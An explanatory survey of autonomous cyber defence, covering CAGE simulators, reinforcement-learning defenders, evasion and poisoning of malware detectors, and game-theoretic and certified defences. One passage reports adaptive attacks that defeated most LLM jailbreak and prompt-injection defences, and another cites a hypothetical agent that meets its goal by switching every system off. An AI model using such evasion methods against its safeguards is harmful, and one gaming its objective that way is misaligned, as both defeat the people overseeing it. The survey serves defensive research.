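# Anticipatory cyber defence: adversarial machine learning and game theory in autonomous defenders

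## Autonomous cyber defence and the attackers it faces

Autonomous cyber defence is software that detects intrusions into a computer network, chooses responses and carries them out without waiting for a person. Anticipatory defence also prepares the software for attacks it has not yet encountered. Most of the methods come from two fields. Adversarial machine learning studies how attackers fool trained models and how engineers can harden those models. Game theory studies choices whose outcomes depend on what an opponent chooses, so it suits cyber defence, where attacker and defender react to each other.

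The argument for automating the response rests mainly on speed. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes intrusions that spread between machines in minutes, while the alerts security staff rely on are mostly noise. Organisations already automate some responses with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when a known signature appears, but these cover only the situations their writers thought of. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute in London define autonomous cyber defence more broadly, as systems that compose and carry out their own courses of action "without direct human tasking". Their report recalls the HermeticWiper malware, which Russia launched on the eve of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Engineers analysed the code and supplied signatures within hours, yet the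 malware was still disabling Ukrainian computers a month later.

Autonomous cyber defence remains at the research stage. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in live use that learned its response policy through reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that most researchers in the field use. In its review of reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, CSET counted five times as many applications to detection as to response, the next largest category.

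### An intrusion in CAGE Challenge 2

Researchers train autonomous defenders in simulators because they cannot let defenders experiment on a working network under attack. The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It underlies the CAGE challenges, public competitions that a working group of The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) has run since 2021. TTCP is a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The second CAGE challenge, which opened to researchers in April 2022 (TTCP, *Call for Submissions*, 2022), is small enough to follow move by move.

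The network supports a factory and has 13 hosts in three subnets. The user subnet has five machines, the enterprise subnet has three servers and the defender's own machine, and the operational subnet has three hosts and the server that keeps the factory running. Firewalls force an attacker to cross the subnets in that order. Under the rules set out in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the attacker begins with root access (full administrative control) on one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there.

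From this foothold the attacker works through five steps:

1. It discovers which machines exist on a subnet.
2. It scans one of them to learn which services are running.
3. It exploits a weakness in a service and gains limited access.
4. It escalates that access to root.
5. On the operational server, it disrupts the service. The challenge calls this move Impact.

Repeating the earlier steps on machine after machine is lateral movement, and most of the intrusion consists of it.

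Each step can leave traces for a detector. Under the rules of TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a later and larger competition, a fast scan for services takes one time step and has a 75% chance of raising an alert, while a stealthy scan takes three steps and has a 25% chance. Each action by an ordinary user also has a 1% chance of raising an alert. In a network with a hundred active users, that would be about one false alert per time step, so a defender that reacted to every alert would spend much of its time on harmless machines.

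The response policy chooses what to do after the detector has run. It can wait and keep monitoring, or analyse one machine more closely, which takes time but does not harm users. It can also place a decoy, which is a fake service. An exploit aimed at the decoy fails, and the resulting alert is unambiguous because only an attacker has a reason to use it. However, the decoy must be in place before the exploit, and some types of decoy do not work on some machines.

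Once the attacker is on a machine, the defender's options depend on timing. The Remove action stops malicious processes, but in CAGE 2 it works only while the attacker has limited access. Escalation always succeeds there, so the defender may have only one time step to use Remove, or none if the exploit gives the attacker root access immediately, as occasionally happens. Once the attacker has root access, only Restore helps. It returns the machine to a known good state, but users cannot use the machine in the meantime. In CAGE 4, a defender can also block traffic between zones, which stops the attacker from crossing but also blocks legitimate users who need the connection.

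In both challenges, the detector is part of the simulator, and its alerts follow rules and probabilities that the designers set. An attacker can choose a quieter scan, but it cannot craft a file or network traffic to evade a trained detector. CAGE scores are therefore evidence only about the response policy.

### How a defender learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act, scoring the outcome and adjusting its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Each of its main terms has a concrete counterpart in CAGE 2.

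| Term | Meaning | In CAGE 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything true of the network at a given moment | Which machines the attacker holds, and with what access |
| Observation | The part of the state, possibly wrong, that reaches the defender | 52 bits, four for each of the 13 hosts |
| Action | A move open to the defender | One of 145 choices per time step |
| Reward | A number that scores each time step | Penalties only, so the best possible total is zero |
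| Policy | The rule that maps observations to actions | Usually a small neural network |

The total of 145 actions comes from 11 that need a target (Analyse, Remove, Restore and eight kinds of decoy), each available on 13 hosts, plus two that need none. This is a modest number, since the game of Go offers up to 361 moves. Real networks offer far more, because every setting on every device is a possible action.

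The reward for one time step, as Kiely and colleagues give it, is:

reward = −0.1 × (hosts − 1) − servers − restore − 10 × impact

Here "hosts" and "servers" are the numbers of each on which the attacker has root. The formula subtracts one because the defender cannot clean the attacker's foothold. "Restore" equals 1 if the defender restored a machine in that step, and "impact" equals 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. For example, the defender loses 1.1 points for each step in which the attacker has root on its foothold, one other user machine and one server.

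These weights determine what a trained defender will tolerate. A single Restore carries the same penalty as an attacker having root access to one extra user machine for ten steps, or to one extra server for one step. A successful Impact carries ten times that penalty. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, object that such formulas draw potentially arbitrary equivalences between events and can push a defender towards riskier behaviour. The problem is worse when designers leave something out. CSET gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it can achieve by switching them all off.

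During training, the policy receives an observation and picks an action, and the simulator computes the consequences and the reward. After many such steps, an algorithm adjusts the network. Many cyber defenders use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy shifts in each adjustment. CSET analysed the code of the entry that won CAGE 2 and found that it updated its networks once every 20,000 steps. Its networks had 20,938 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) in total, compared with 8.2 million in AlphaGo, the program that beat the human champion at Go.

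A network defender works under partial observability, meaning that its policy must act on an observation from which it cannot fully recover the state. A quiet scan may leave no alert, and an alert may come from a harmless user. *Beyond CAGE* (2022) adds that the defender is not told which attacker it is facing. Bates and colleagues point out that an attacker can take a machine and lose it again within one time step, so that neither the observation nor the reward reflects the compromise. Memory also matters, because a scan ten steps ago may explain an alert now, but a policy that receives only the current observation cannot connect the two.

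### Several defenders on a larger network

CAGE Challenge 4, which TTCP released in February 2024, replaces the single defender with five that have to cooperate. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain the change in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* by arguing that one agent copes poorly with a large enterprise network. The new network belongs to a fictional military base with a headquarters, two deployed networks and a contractor network that nobody defends. Each security zone has a random number of servers (one to six) and user machines (three to ten). Some defenders can exchange messages, but only eight bits at a time.

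Actions now also take time. A Restore takes five steps, during which the defender can do nothing else. Simulated users work on every machine, and the defenders lose points when those users cannot do their jobs. The penalties change with the phase of the mission. Users also make mistakes, such as opening a phishing email, that let in new attackers far from the original foothold. There can be one attacker in each zone.

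### Static and adaptive attackers

The attackers in both challenges are scripts, and CAGE 2 has three. B-line is given the network's layout in advance and takes the shortest route to the operational server. Meander does not have the layout and tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise that there is no threat.

The attacker in CAGE 4 is less regular but just as fixed. It picks its next move at random, with odds that depend on what it has already achieved on the machine. For example, when it has limited access to a machine on a subnet it has not yet scanned, it escalates half the time and explores half the time. Rice and colleagues wrote a variant with the same moves but different odds, so that it escalates 90% of the time in that situation. Both attackers are static because their rules stay the same whichever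 defender they meet. A static attacker can still act at random and respond to events, for instance by going back to a machine from which the defender has removed it.

An adaptive attacker changes its behaviour to suit the defender it faces. It might probe the defender over several intrusions and keep what worked, or obtain a copy of the defender's policy and search it for weaknesses offline. It might be a learning program, trained against the defender until it finds an attack that works.

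The distinction matters because a defender can do well against scripted attackers by learning their scripts. The winner of the first CAGE challenge had one policy trained against B-line, another trained against Meander, and a third that only chose between them. Several entries to CAGE 2 used the same approach, and Kiely and colleagues judged this class of design the most capable in the competition. One such entry, which also used some hand-written rules, lost an average of about 14 points over 100 steps against B-line, little more than the penalty for one Impact. That is a good result against B-line, but the design assumes that the attacker will resemble one from training, and an adaptive attacker has good reason to behave differently.

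### Three ways to attack a learned defence

In a separate study, CSET argues that machine learning creates new dependencies and so enlarges the attack surface, the set of points at which an attacker can do damage. For an autonomous defender, these points fall into three groups.

An attacker can deceive the detectors by altering malicious files or traffic until a trained model classifies them as harmless, a technique known as evasion. Even an excellent response policy may then do nothing, because no alert reaches it.

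In tampering, the attacker changes what the policy observes, so that a compromised machine looks clean or a clean one looks compromised, or corrupts the data and experience from which the defender learns (poisoning). A defender's exposure depends partly on where it runs. CSET notes that if it makes its decisions in a remote data centre, attackers gain opportunities to interfere with its communications with the systems it protects. If it runs on the defended network, attackers will probably find it easy to steal and reverse-engineer.

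A stolen copy is most useful for the remaining kind of attack, which exploits the defender's habits through ordinary moves. For example, a CAGE 4 defender might restore a machine after every alert. During one phase of the mission, the defender loses ten points each time a piece of local work fails in a critical zone, and a machine can do no work while it is being restored. An attacker who knew of the habit could run noisy scans across the zone to prompt the defender to take its own machines offline. The alerts would be genuine and the observations accurate, so neither a better detector nor a more secure data feed would fix the problem, which is the defender's predictable policy.

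### Two senses of anticipation

"Anticipatory" covers two activities at different times. The first is preparing, before deployment, for attacks that nobody has yet seen. The designer cannot list those attacks, so they assume limits on what an attacker can do, such as how far it can alter a file or which moves it can make on a network, and look for a defence that works against any attack within those limits. They can train the defence against deliberately difficult inputs, or solve a game between the two sides for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. How well either defence works depends on how accurate the assumption about the attacker's abilities is.

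The other activity is forecasting during an intrusion, in which the defender uses the alerts received so far to estimate what the attacker will do next. If someone has just scanned an enterprise server, the defender can reasonably guess that an exploit against that server will follow, and a decoy there may catch it. A decoy in CAGE 4 takes two time steps to set up, so the defender needs the forecast at least that far ahead for it to be useful. An adaptive attacker that knows what the defender expects can begin in the usual way and then attack elsewhere.

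### Colbaugh and Glass's predictive defence

Work on preparatory anticipation began before the CAGE simulators existed. In *Predictive defense against evolving adversaries*, an early example, Colbaugh and Glass (2012) proposed combining game theory with machine learning for this purpose. They started from the problem that most machine learning assumes future data will resemble the training data. This assumption fails in security because attackers produce part of the future data and shape it to defeat the model. They tested their approach on spam filtering, so their defender classifies messages and does not choose between responses.

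They first checked whether attackers change in a predictable way. They assembled about 128,000 emails from 1999 to 2006 and counted how often each one used each word in a vocabulary of more than 250,000. They then used a standard mathematical technique to compress those counts into 20 combined features. Over 30 months, the feature they plotted drifted steadily in spam towards its value in legitimate mail, which hardly moved. Colbaugh, Glass and Zage (2013), in *Increasing Cyber Resilience via Predictability-Based Defense*, later repeated the check on six collections of spam, phishing and malware, and found that the malicious value moved towards the harmless one in 28 of 30 cases.

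The proposal turns this drift into a game. Each message is a list of feature values, x, with a label, y, for spam or legitimate. The filter is a list of weights, w, and it classifies a message by the sign of the weighted sum wᵀx. The attacker picks a shift, a, to add to the messages. The two sides then compete over one quantity, which the defender tries to make small and the attacker tries to make large:

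min over w, max over a: −α‖a‖³ + β‖w‖³ + Σ loss(y, wᵀ(x + a))

The sum on the right measures the filter's mistakes on the shifted messages. The α term penalises the attacker for large shifts, because a spam message that is changed too much no longer sells anything. The β term penalises extreme weights, which would fit the old data too closely. The solution gives a predicted attack and a filter prepared for it.

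The compression to 20 features was essential. Earlier game models had stalled because attackers had too many possible moves and realistic attacks were hard to describe from scratch. Colbaugh and Glass avoided both problems by treating an attack as a small change to recorded messages.

They trained the filter once, on the 1,000 oldest legitimate emails and the 1,000 oldest spam messages, and ran it without retraining on the next four years of mail. Its accuracy barely fell, while a well-tuned naive Bayes filter, a common and effective type, became substantially worse. This is good evidence that the method can forecast slow drift. However, the spammers in the archive had never encountered the new filter, so they had no chance to respond to it.

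The paper's second forecasting method does not model the attacker. It extrapolates from the weights of successive past filters to obtain a filter for a future date.

To counter an attacker who tries to work out how the filter operates, Colbaugh and Glass also trained two filters on different random subsets of the features and alternated between them at random. On unaltered mail, the alternating pair was slightly less accurate than a single filter with all the features, at 96.2% against 98.4%. Against the attacks that their own formula computed as optimal, the pair scored 86.8% and the single filter 66.1%. They called these tests preliminary, and the attacker was a simple one that applied the same shift to every message.

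## Deceiving learned attack detectors, and the countermeasures

Like Colbaugh and Glass's spam filter, a learned attack detector computes a score from a list of numerical features. It raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The features might be which permissions a program requests, or how many packets and bytes a network connection carries.

Attackers can evade a detector while it is in use or poison it while it is learning. Security teams regularly retrain malware detectors on new samples, which gives poisoners repeated opportunities. An attacker who gets malware into that data with a "harmless" label teaches the detector to accept similar malware. Poisoning requires a way into the training data, but evasion only requires attackers to control their own file or traffic. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026), a study of detectors for networks of small connected devices,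 focuses on evasion because it is the more common and feasible attack.

### A linear example

Suppose a detector has three features with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and raises an alarm when the score is above 0. A malicious sample scores 0.4, so the detector catches it. Now suppose the attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.5 in either direction. All the weights are positive, so its best move is to lower every feature by 0.5. The score falls by

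0.5 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5

The new score is −0.1, so the detector misses the attack. Shifting only one feature would not have been enough, because lowering even the first feature, which has the largest weight, would leave the score at 0.1.

For any linear detector, the worst shift of size ε lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker lowers features with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. Dividing the score by that sum gives the smallest shift, here 0.4, that brings the sample down to the threshold. An attacker can use a neural network's gradient in the same way, since the network has no single set of weights like these and the gradient measures how quickly the score changes with each feature. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many small steps along the gradient and pulls back any feature that leaves the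 allowed range.

Poisoning the training data could hide the same sample without altering it. If the corrupted data raised the alarm threshold from 0 to 0.5, the sample's original score of 0.4 would no longer trigger an alarm.

### What working programs and real traffic allow

An attacker can slightly change any pixel of an image, but altered malware must still run and do its job. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for a realistic attack: the attacker must have the means to make the change, the malicious behaviour must survive, the change must withstand any clean-up before detection, and the result must look plausible. Code that an attacker adds to alter one feature also usually alters others. In the linear example, if the malware depends on whatever the first feature measures, the attacker can lower only the other two. The score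 then falls to 0.2, which still triggers the alarm.

*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) altered summary records of network connections, but kept packet and byte counts as non-negative whole numbers, kept retransmitted bytes below total bytes, and left the protocol unchanged. A record that obeys all these rules may still not correspond to any traffic that an attacker could send.

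Tests that alter features directly therefore tend to overstate the danger. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked one Windows malware detector with both PGD, which they applied to the features, and MalGuise, which edits the program file. PGD succeeded every time, while MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time. MalGuise reroutes some of the program's function calls through a new section filled with instructions that do nothing, and searches for the combination of rerouted calls that lowers the detector's score most. Having to edit a program file explains only part of the gap, because PGD also had full access to the model while MalGuise had access only to its scores.

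Other realistic attacks do much better. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes one that can alter only outgoing packets, as it sends them, yet evaded most of the classifiers tested at least 64.2% of the time. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) found even higher rates for Android malware. They used 224,965 apps from Google Play, training detectors on those from 2021, updating them monthly and testing them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attackers could only add material to an app. They grafted up to 100 code fragments from harmless apps onto each malicious one, so that the features suggesting it was harmless outweighed those suggesting it was malicious. The researchers calculated the result from each fragment's recorded effect on the features.

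An attacker with full knowledge of the detector hid an average of 96.4% of the malware that unprotected detectors had caught. One that knew nothing about the features and added fragments at random still hid 62.3%, so criminals would not need gradients or a stolen model to hide much of their malware.

Spammers have used a simple version of this trick for over two decades. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how spammers inserted innocent words into their emails and broke up suspicious ones with punctuation, then switched to new tricks once filters caught these. By 2011 they were designing message templates to score low on current filters, according to *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011). Herzog and colleagues also cite a research team that evaded the phishing detector then running in the Chrome browser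 by adding features typical of legitimate pages.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training chooses the model's weights, θ, to minimise its average loss, a measure of its mistakes. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst version of each sample that an attacker could produce:

min over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε: loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a sample's features, y is its true label, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the most that any one feature can move. Colbaugh and Glass's spam filter solved a similar problem, but their attacker applied the same shift to every message, while here each sample has its own δ.

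Training alternates between attack and repair:

1. Take a batch of labelled samples and give each a random starting change within the limit.
2. Compute how the loss varies with each feature, and move every feature a small step in the direction that raises it.
3. Pull back any feature that has moved further than ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered samples, keeping their true labels.
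6. Take a new batch and attack the updated model.

For a linear detector, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. The detector is sure to catch a malicious sample after perturbation only if the sample's original score exceeds ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example that product is 0.5, so training would push the weights toward separating malware from harmless samples by a wider margin.

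The method works on malware, at least against the attack used in training. Li and colleagues used PGD in training and cut that attack's success rate from 100% to as little as 3.2%. Their detector learns from a large stock of older malware and a few recent samples. Training with only the recent samples altered by MalGuise cut MalGuise's success rate from 13% to 5.1%, with little effect on the detection of ordinary malware. Altering the older malware too lowered the rate to 3.2%, but detection of malware fell by 32–44% and the training overhead was 76.8-fold.

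Neither kind of training protected the detector against the other attack, so training against the wrong one may leave it no safer.

### Guarantees

Some defences come with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the detector's decision. *RS-Del* (2023) provides one for raw program files. It makes many copies of a file, deletes bytes from each at random, classifies the copies and takes a vote. The deletions remove much of any small edit, so the edit can change only a limited share of the votes. The method can guarantee a decision against up to 128 inserted, deleted or substituted bytes without a significant loss of accuracy, but heavier random deletion reduces accuracy on ordinary files.

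For a 10-kilobyte file, that guarantee covers more than 10^606 possible variants. But its 128-byte limit is small compared with the changes an attacker can make by appending a whole section to a program, as MalGuise does. RS-Del also improved resistance to published attacks that made much larger changes, but it offers no guarantee against them.

MalSets, an Android detector by Herzog and colleagues, has a different guarantee, one that covers additions of any size. In the linear example, every weight is positive, so an attacker who could only raise features could never lower the score. Real linear detectors also give negative weights to features common in harmless apps, and attackers can exploit these by adding code. MalSets converts each item in an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of numbers. It keeps the highest value in each position across all items and combines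 these values using only positive weights, so nothing an attacker adds can lower the score.

The drawback is that the detector can no longer treat harmless features as evidence that an app is benign. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct (100 is perfect). Each month, analysts labelled 400 new apps, mostly those the detector classified with the least confidence, and the detector was trained on these labels. The middle column shows the scores when the attacker altered every malicious app until the detector classified it as benign. The last column shows the scores when the attacker kept altering each app until the detector's confidence was also high enough that the app would not be sent to the analysts.

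| Detector | No attacker | Altered malware | Altered to avoid analysts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 38.3 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DRMD (neural network) | 43.6 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| MalSets without its guarantee | 48.1 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| MonoGBT (earlier detector with the same guarantee) | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

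None of the attackers evaded the two guaranteed detectors. However, fresh labels also restored much of the performance of the better unguaranteed detectors. Against the simpler attacker, MalSets finished less than two points ahead of its unguaranteed version, which was nearly ten points better when nobody attacked. The guarantee is therefore most useful where attacks are common and the attacker can also avoid the analysts. It does not cover attackers that remove or disguise code, which the study left out.

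### Input checks and ensembles

An input check is a second model that looks for signs of tampering. *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* tested one that caught most of the altered traffic. The check is separate, so it does not change the detector's own accuracy, but its false alarms still burden the overall system. MalProtect, a malware defence that *EGAMA-RC* (2026) describes, monitors the sequence of queries for signs of probing. This could expose an attacker who needs many attempts, but not one who practises on a stolen copy of the detector.

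Both kinds of check assume that an attack leaves a recognisable trace. An attacker who knows about the check can look for a change that gets past both the check and the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten such methods this way, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

An ensemble runs several models and averages their scores or takes a vote. This defence relies on the assumption that a change which fools one model will not fool most of the others. Accuracy on unaltered inputs usually holds up or improves, but every model has to process every input. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) shows that, in the worst case, an averaged ensemble can be less robust than its weakest member.

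### Classification as a game

Adversarial training is a two-player game in which the model minimises the loss that the attacker maximises. Dalvi and colleagues set out a fuller game in 2004, in which each side has its own gains and losses. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from mistakes, and measuring a feature may also count against it. The attacker gains when a malicious message gets through, but every change it makes to the message reduces that gain.

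The attacker looks for the set of changes that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss to itself, and makes them only if that loss is less than the value of success. Suppose that in the linear example, lowering the first feature by 0.5 loses the attacker 5 units of value and lowering either of the others loses it 1. The attacker has to lower the score by at least 0.4, so it needs to change the first two features, for a total loss of 6. If a successful attack is worth only 4, the attacker will not make the changes. The defender can therefore deter some attacks by relying on features that the attacker can change only at a large loss.

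The filter computes the attacker's best plan, then recalculates its probabilities for mail altered according to that plan. In tests on spam, this filter greatly outperformed a standard one. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium exists in the special case where every change has the same cost, but found that computing one is generally intractable. They therefore analysed one move by each side. In their model, the attacker assumes that the filter does not expect an attack, and both sides know each other's costs.

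Brückner and Scheffer changed the order of play. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits first, and the other (the follower) sees the choice before responding. Their filter is the leader and the spammer is the follower:

min over w: max over D in R(w): filter's cost(w, D)

Here w is the filter's weights, D is the altered mail and R(w) is the set of responses that are best for the spammer. The maximum only breaks ties between these responses, cautiously assuming that the spammer will choose the one worst for the filter. Adversarial training is based on the more pessimistic assumption that the attacker wants to cause as much loss as possible. A fraudster wants profit, which is not exactly opposed to the email provider's goals, and a filter built for the wrong opponent may lose accuracy without any benefit.

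Brückner and Scheffer also explain that a Nash equilibrium protects the filter only if the attacker plays its own part of the equilibrium, there is only one equilibrium, and the attacker knows nothing about the filter before acting. An attacker that can send test messages breaks the last condition. The Stackelberg version avoids that problem, but it places one optimisation inside another, which is hard to solve even in simple cases. Brückner and Scheffer make it manageable by showing that, under certain assumptions, the spammer's best response moves each message's features along the direction of the filter's weights, so the only unknown is how far each message moves.

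### When a random choice helps

In the Stackelberg game the attacker sees the filter before acting. The defender can still hide which detector will check each input by choosing among several at random. Suppose one change evades detector A, a different change evades detector B, and the attacker can make only one of them. The attacker always gets through if the defender always uses the same detector, but fails half the time if the defender tosses a coin to choose between them. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives a similar example and proves that its version of the game always has approximate equilibria in mixed strategies.

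*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst-case guarantee. The proof assumes that the attacker is penalised, either for each input altered or for the size of the change. Other game models also favour mixtures, such as the one in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), where the best defence is a random choice among classifiers with different thresholds.

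The advantage disappears if a single change available to the attacker evades every detector in the mixture, or if the attacker can learn which detector will be used. It also shrinks with repeated attempts. If a fresh coin toss picks the detector each time, an attacker with three tries gets through at least once with probability 7/8, unless the defender blocks the attacker after an early failure.

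A fixed combination of detectors may also work as well as randomising. In the two-detector example, the defender could run both and raise an alarm if either fires. This would catch the attacker every time, but the defender would have to handle false alarms from both. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows more generally that a majority vote over enough random versions of a classifier, drawn once in advance, can be nearly as robust as the randomised classifier.

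Mixtures that work in theory can also be hard to train. Pinot and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture, it classified 55% of the images correctly, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) found in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the adapted attack was too weak. It followed the average gradient of the two networks, so it attacked an average model that was not in the mixture. The resulting change to an image could fail to fool either network.

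Their own attack worked through the networks in turn. Against one mixture built by the same method, accuracy was 61.1% under the adapted PGD attack but 40.7% under the new one. The adversarially trained network alone scored 45.7% under PGD. The mixture was also worse than the single network for all the other architectures and datasets in their main tests. Pinot and colleagues' theorem still stands, because it establishes only that a better mixture exists. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* suggests building such a mixture from equally robust models, because a random choice between models can never be less robust than the weakest of them, so the mixture could not do worse than one model alone. In the failed mixture, the second network had been trained only on attacks against the first.

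### How published defences fared against adaptive attackers

That mixture's failure fits a years-old pattern. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. The designers had argued that each defence could withstand an attacker with full access to the model, but seven depended on making the gradient hard to use, through steps with no gradient, random changes to the input, or calculations so deep that the gradient vanished or exploded.

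Hiding the gradient stops an attack like PGD from finding a harmful change, but the change still exists. For steps with no gradient, the researchers ran the real defence forwards, then used a smooth approximation to calculate how to change the input. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences that relied on hidden gradients completely and one partly, while keeping their changes within the limits set by each defence's designers. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, compared with about 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered images.

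Researchers then began testing their own defences with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen more defences whose developers had attempted such attacks. No single method would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks need careful tuning to each defence and cannot be automated.

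The problem has since reappeared in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve of these defences. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model processes. The team attacked them using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work and gave it ample computing power.

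Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them:

- Two defences that emphasise the user's real request, by marking or repeating trusted text, went from as low as 1% to above 95%.
- MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, went from 2% to 96%.
- Four filters that screen text for attacks are the closest to malware detectors. Three let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth 71%.
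- MELON, which relies on a test prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know, failed 76% of the time against an attacker unaware of the defence and 95% against one that knew how it worked.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between two ways of training on attacks, and the distinction also applies to detectors. Training on a fixed collection of attacks does not make a model robust, whereas training that computes new attacks against the current model, as in the six steps above, has given real robustness to the kind of attack it computes. By May 2026 little had changed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists adversarial training and certified defences as the defences that survive adaptive testing. But it finds that adversarial training reduces ordinary accuracy and does not protect against other kinds of attack, while certified defences usually cover only very small changes.

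These results come from images and text, where an attacker has more freedom than a malware author, who must keep the program working. Herzog and colleagues' Android tests suggest that this constraint offers limited protection. Against most detectors without guarantees, their best-informed attacker hid nearly all the malware the detector had previously caught. Automated attacks may also miss weaknesses that people would find. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

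## Attacking the policy that chooses the response

A response policy acts on a network that its own earlier actions have shaped, so one false observation can change the action it chooses, the state that follows and every decision after that. When a detector misclassifies a file, by contrast, the mistake does not affect how it classifies the next one.

Suppose an attacker in CAGE 2 suppresses the alert from an exploit on an enterprise server. The defender waits, and the attacker escalates to root. The defender then loses points at every step until it restores the server, and in the meantime the attacker can move on towards the operational server. Even if every later alert is accurate, the defender receives it in a worse position.

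In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2023), Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues trained an agent to command an army in the video game StarCraft II, then made small changes to the map image and unit data it received. The agent's troops normally destroyed most of the enemy in the first 100 steps, but under attack it sent them to areas with no enemy, and they were eventually killed. A partly trained agent was harder to mislead, because small changes to its observations rarely changed its choice of action, but it fought less well even without interference.

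### Tampering, poisoning and steering

An attacker can mislead a trained policy by tampering with its observations, or poison its training so that it chooses badly even when its observations are accurate. A defender that keeps learning after deployment is exposed to both attacks, because false observations also enter its training data.

An attacker can also steer the defender into situations it handles badly, without altering the data. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes an early test on a ten-node network, where the defender could isolate a host or move it to another network, including one designed to trap intruders. The defender performed acceptably against an attacker that followed ATT&CK, a public catalogue of real attackers' techniques. Its performance fell significantly when the researchers added harmless-looking actions to the attacker's behaviour.

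Similar failures occur in other games. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work in which a player with an adversarial policy easily beat a well-trained opponent. Learned attackers such as *Trident* (2026) now exploit already trained CAGE 4 defenders. Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues argue in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) that no single game with fixed rules can represent network defence. They built a simulation framework in which attackers can also poison or deceive the defender.

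### The price of distrusting a quiet host

A small example shows why a defender cannot simply distrust its observations. Suppose that 20% of hosts are compromised, restoring a host costs 1, and ignoring a compromised host costs 10. If the detector raises an alert on every compromised host and never on a clean one, the best policy is to restore a host only after an alert, at an average cost of 0.2 per host.

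If the attacker hides half the alerts, 10 of 100 hosts raise an alert and 90 look clean, but 10 of those 90 are compromised. A host that looks clean is compromised with probability 10/90, or 0.111. Waiting has an expected loss of 10 × 0.111 = 1.11, while restoring has a loss of 1, so the defender should restore every host, even though 80 of the 100 are clean.

If the attacker hides a share h of the alerts, the probability that a quiet host is compromised is:

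P = 0.2h / (0.2h + 0.8)

Waiting has a lower average loss when 10 × P is less than 1, which means h is below 4/9, or about 44%. The table shows each policy's average loss per host.

| Alerts hidden | Restore only after an alert | Restore every host |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 44% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| All | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Restoring every host reduces the loss by 0.10 per host when the attacker hides half the alerts, but increases it by 0.80 when nobody is tampering. If tampering at that level comes and goes, restoring every host is better on average only when the tampering is present more than about 89% of the time.

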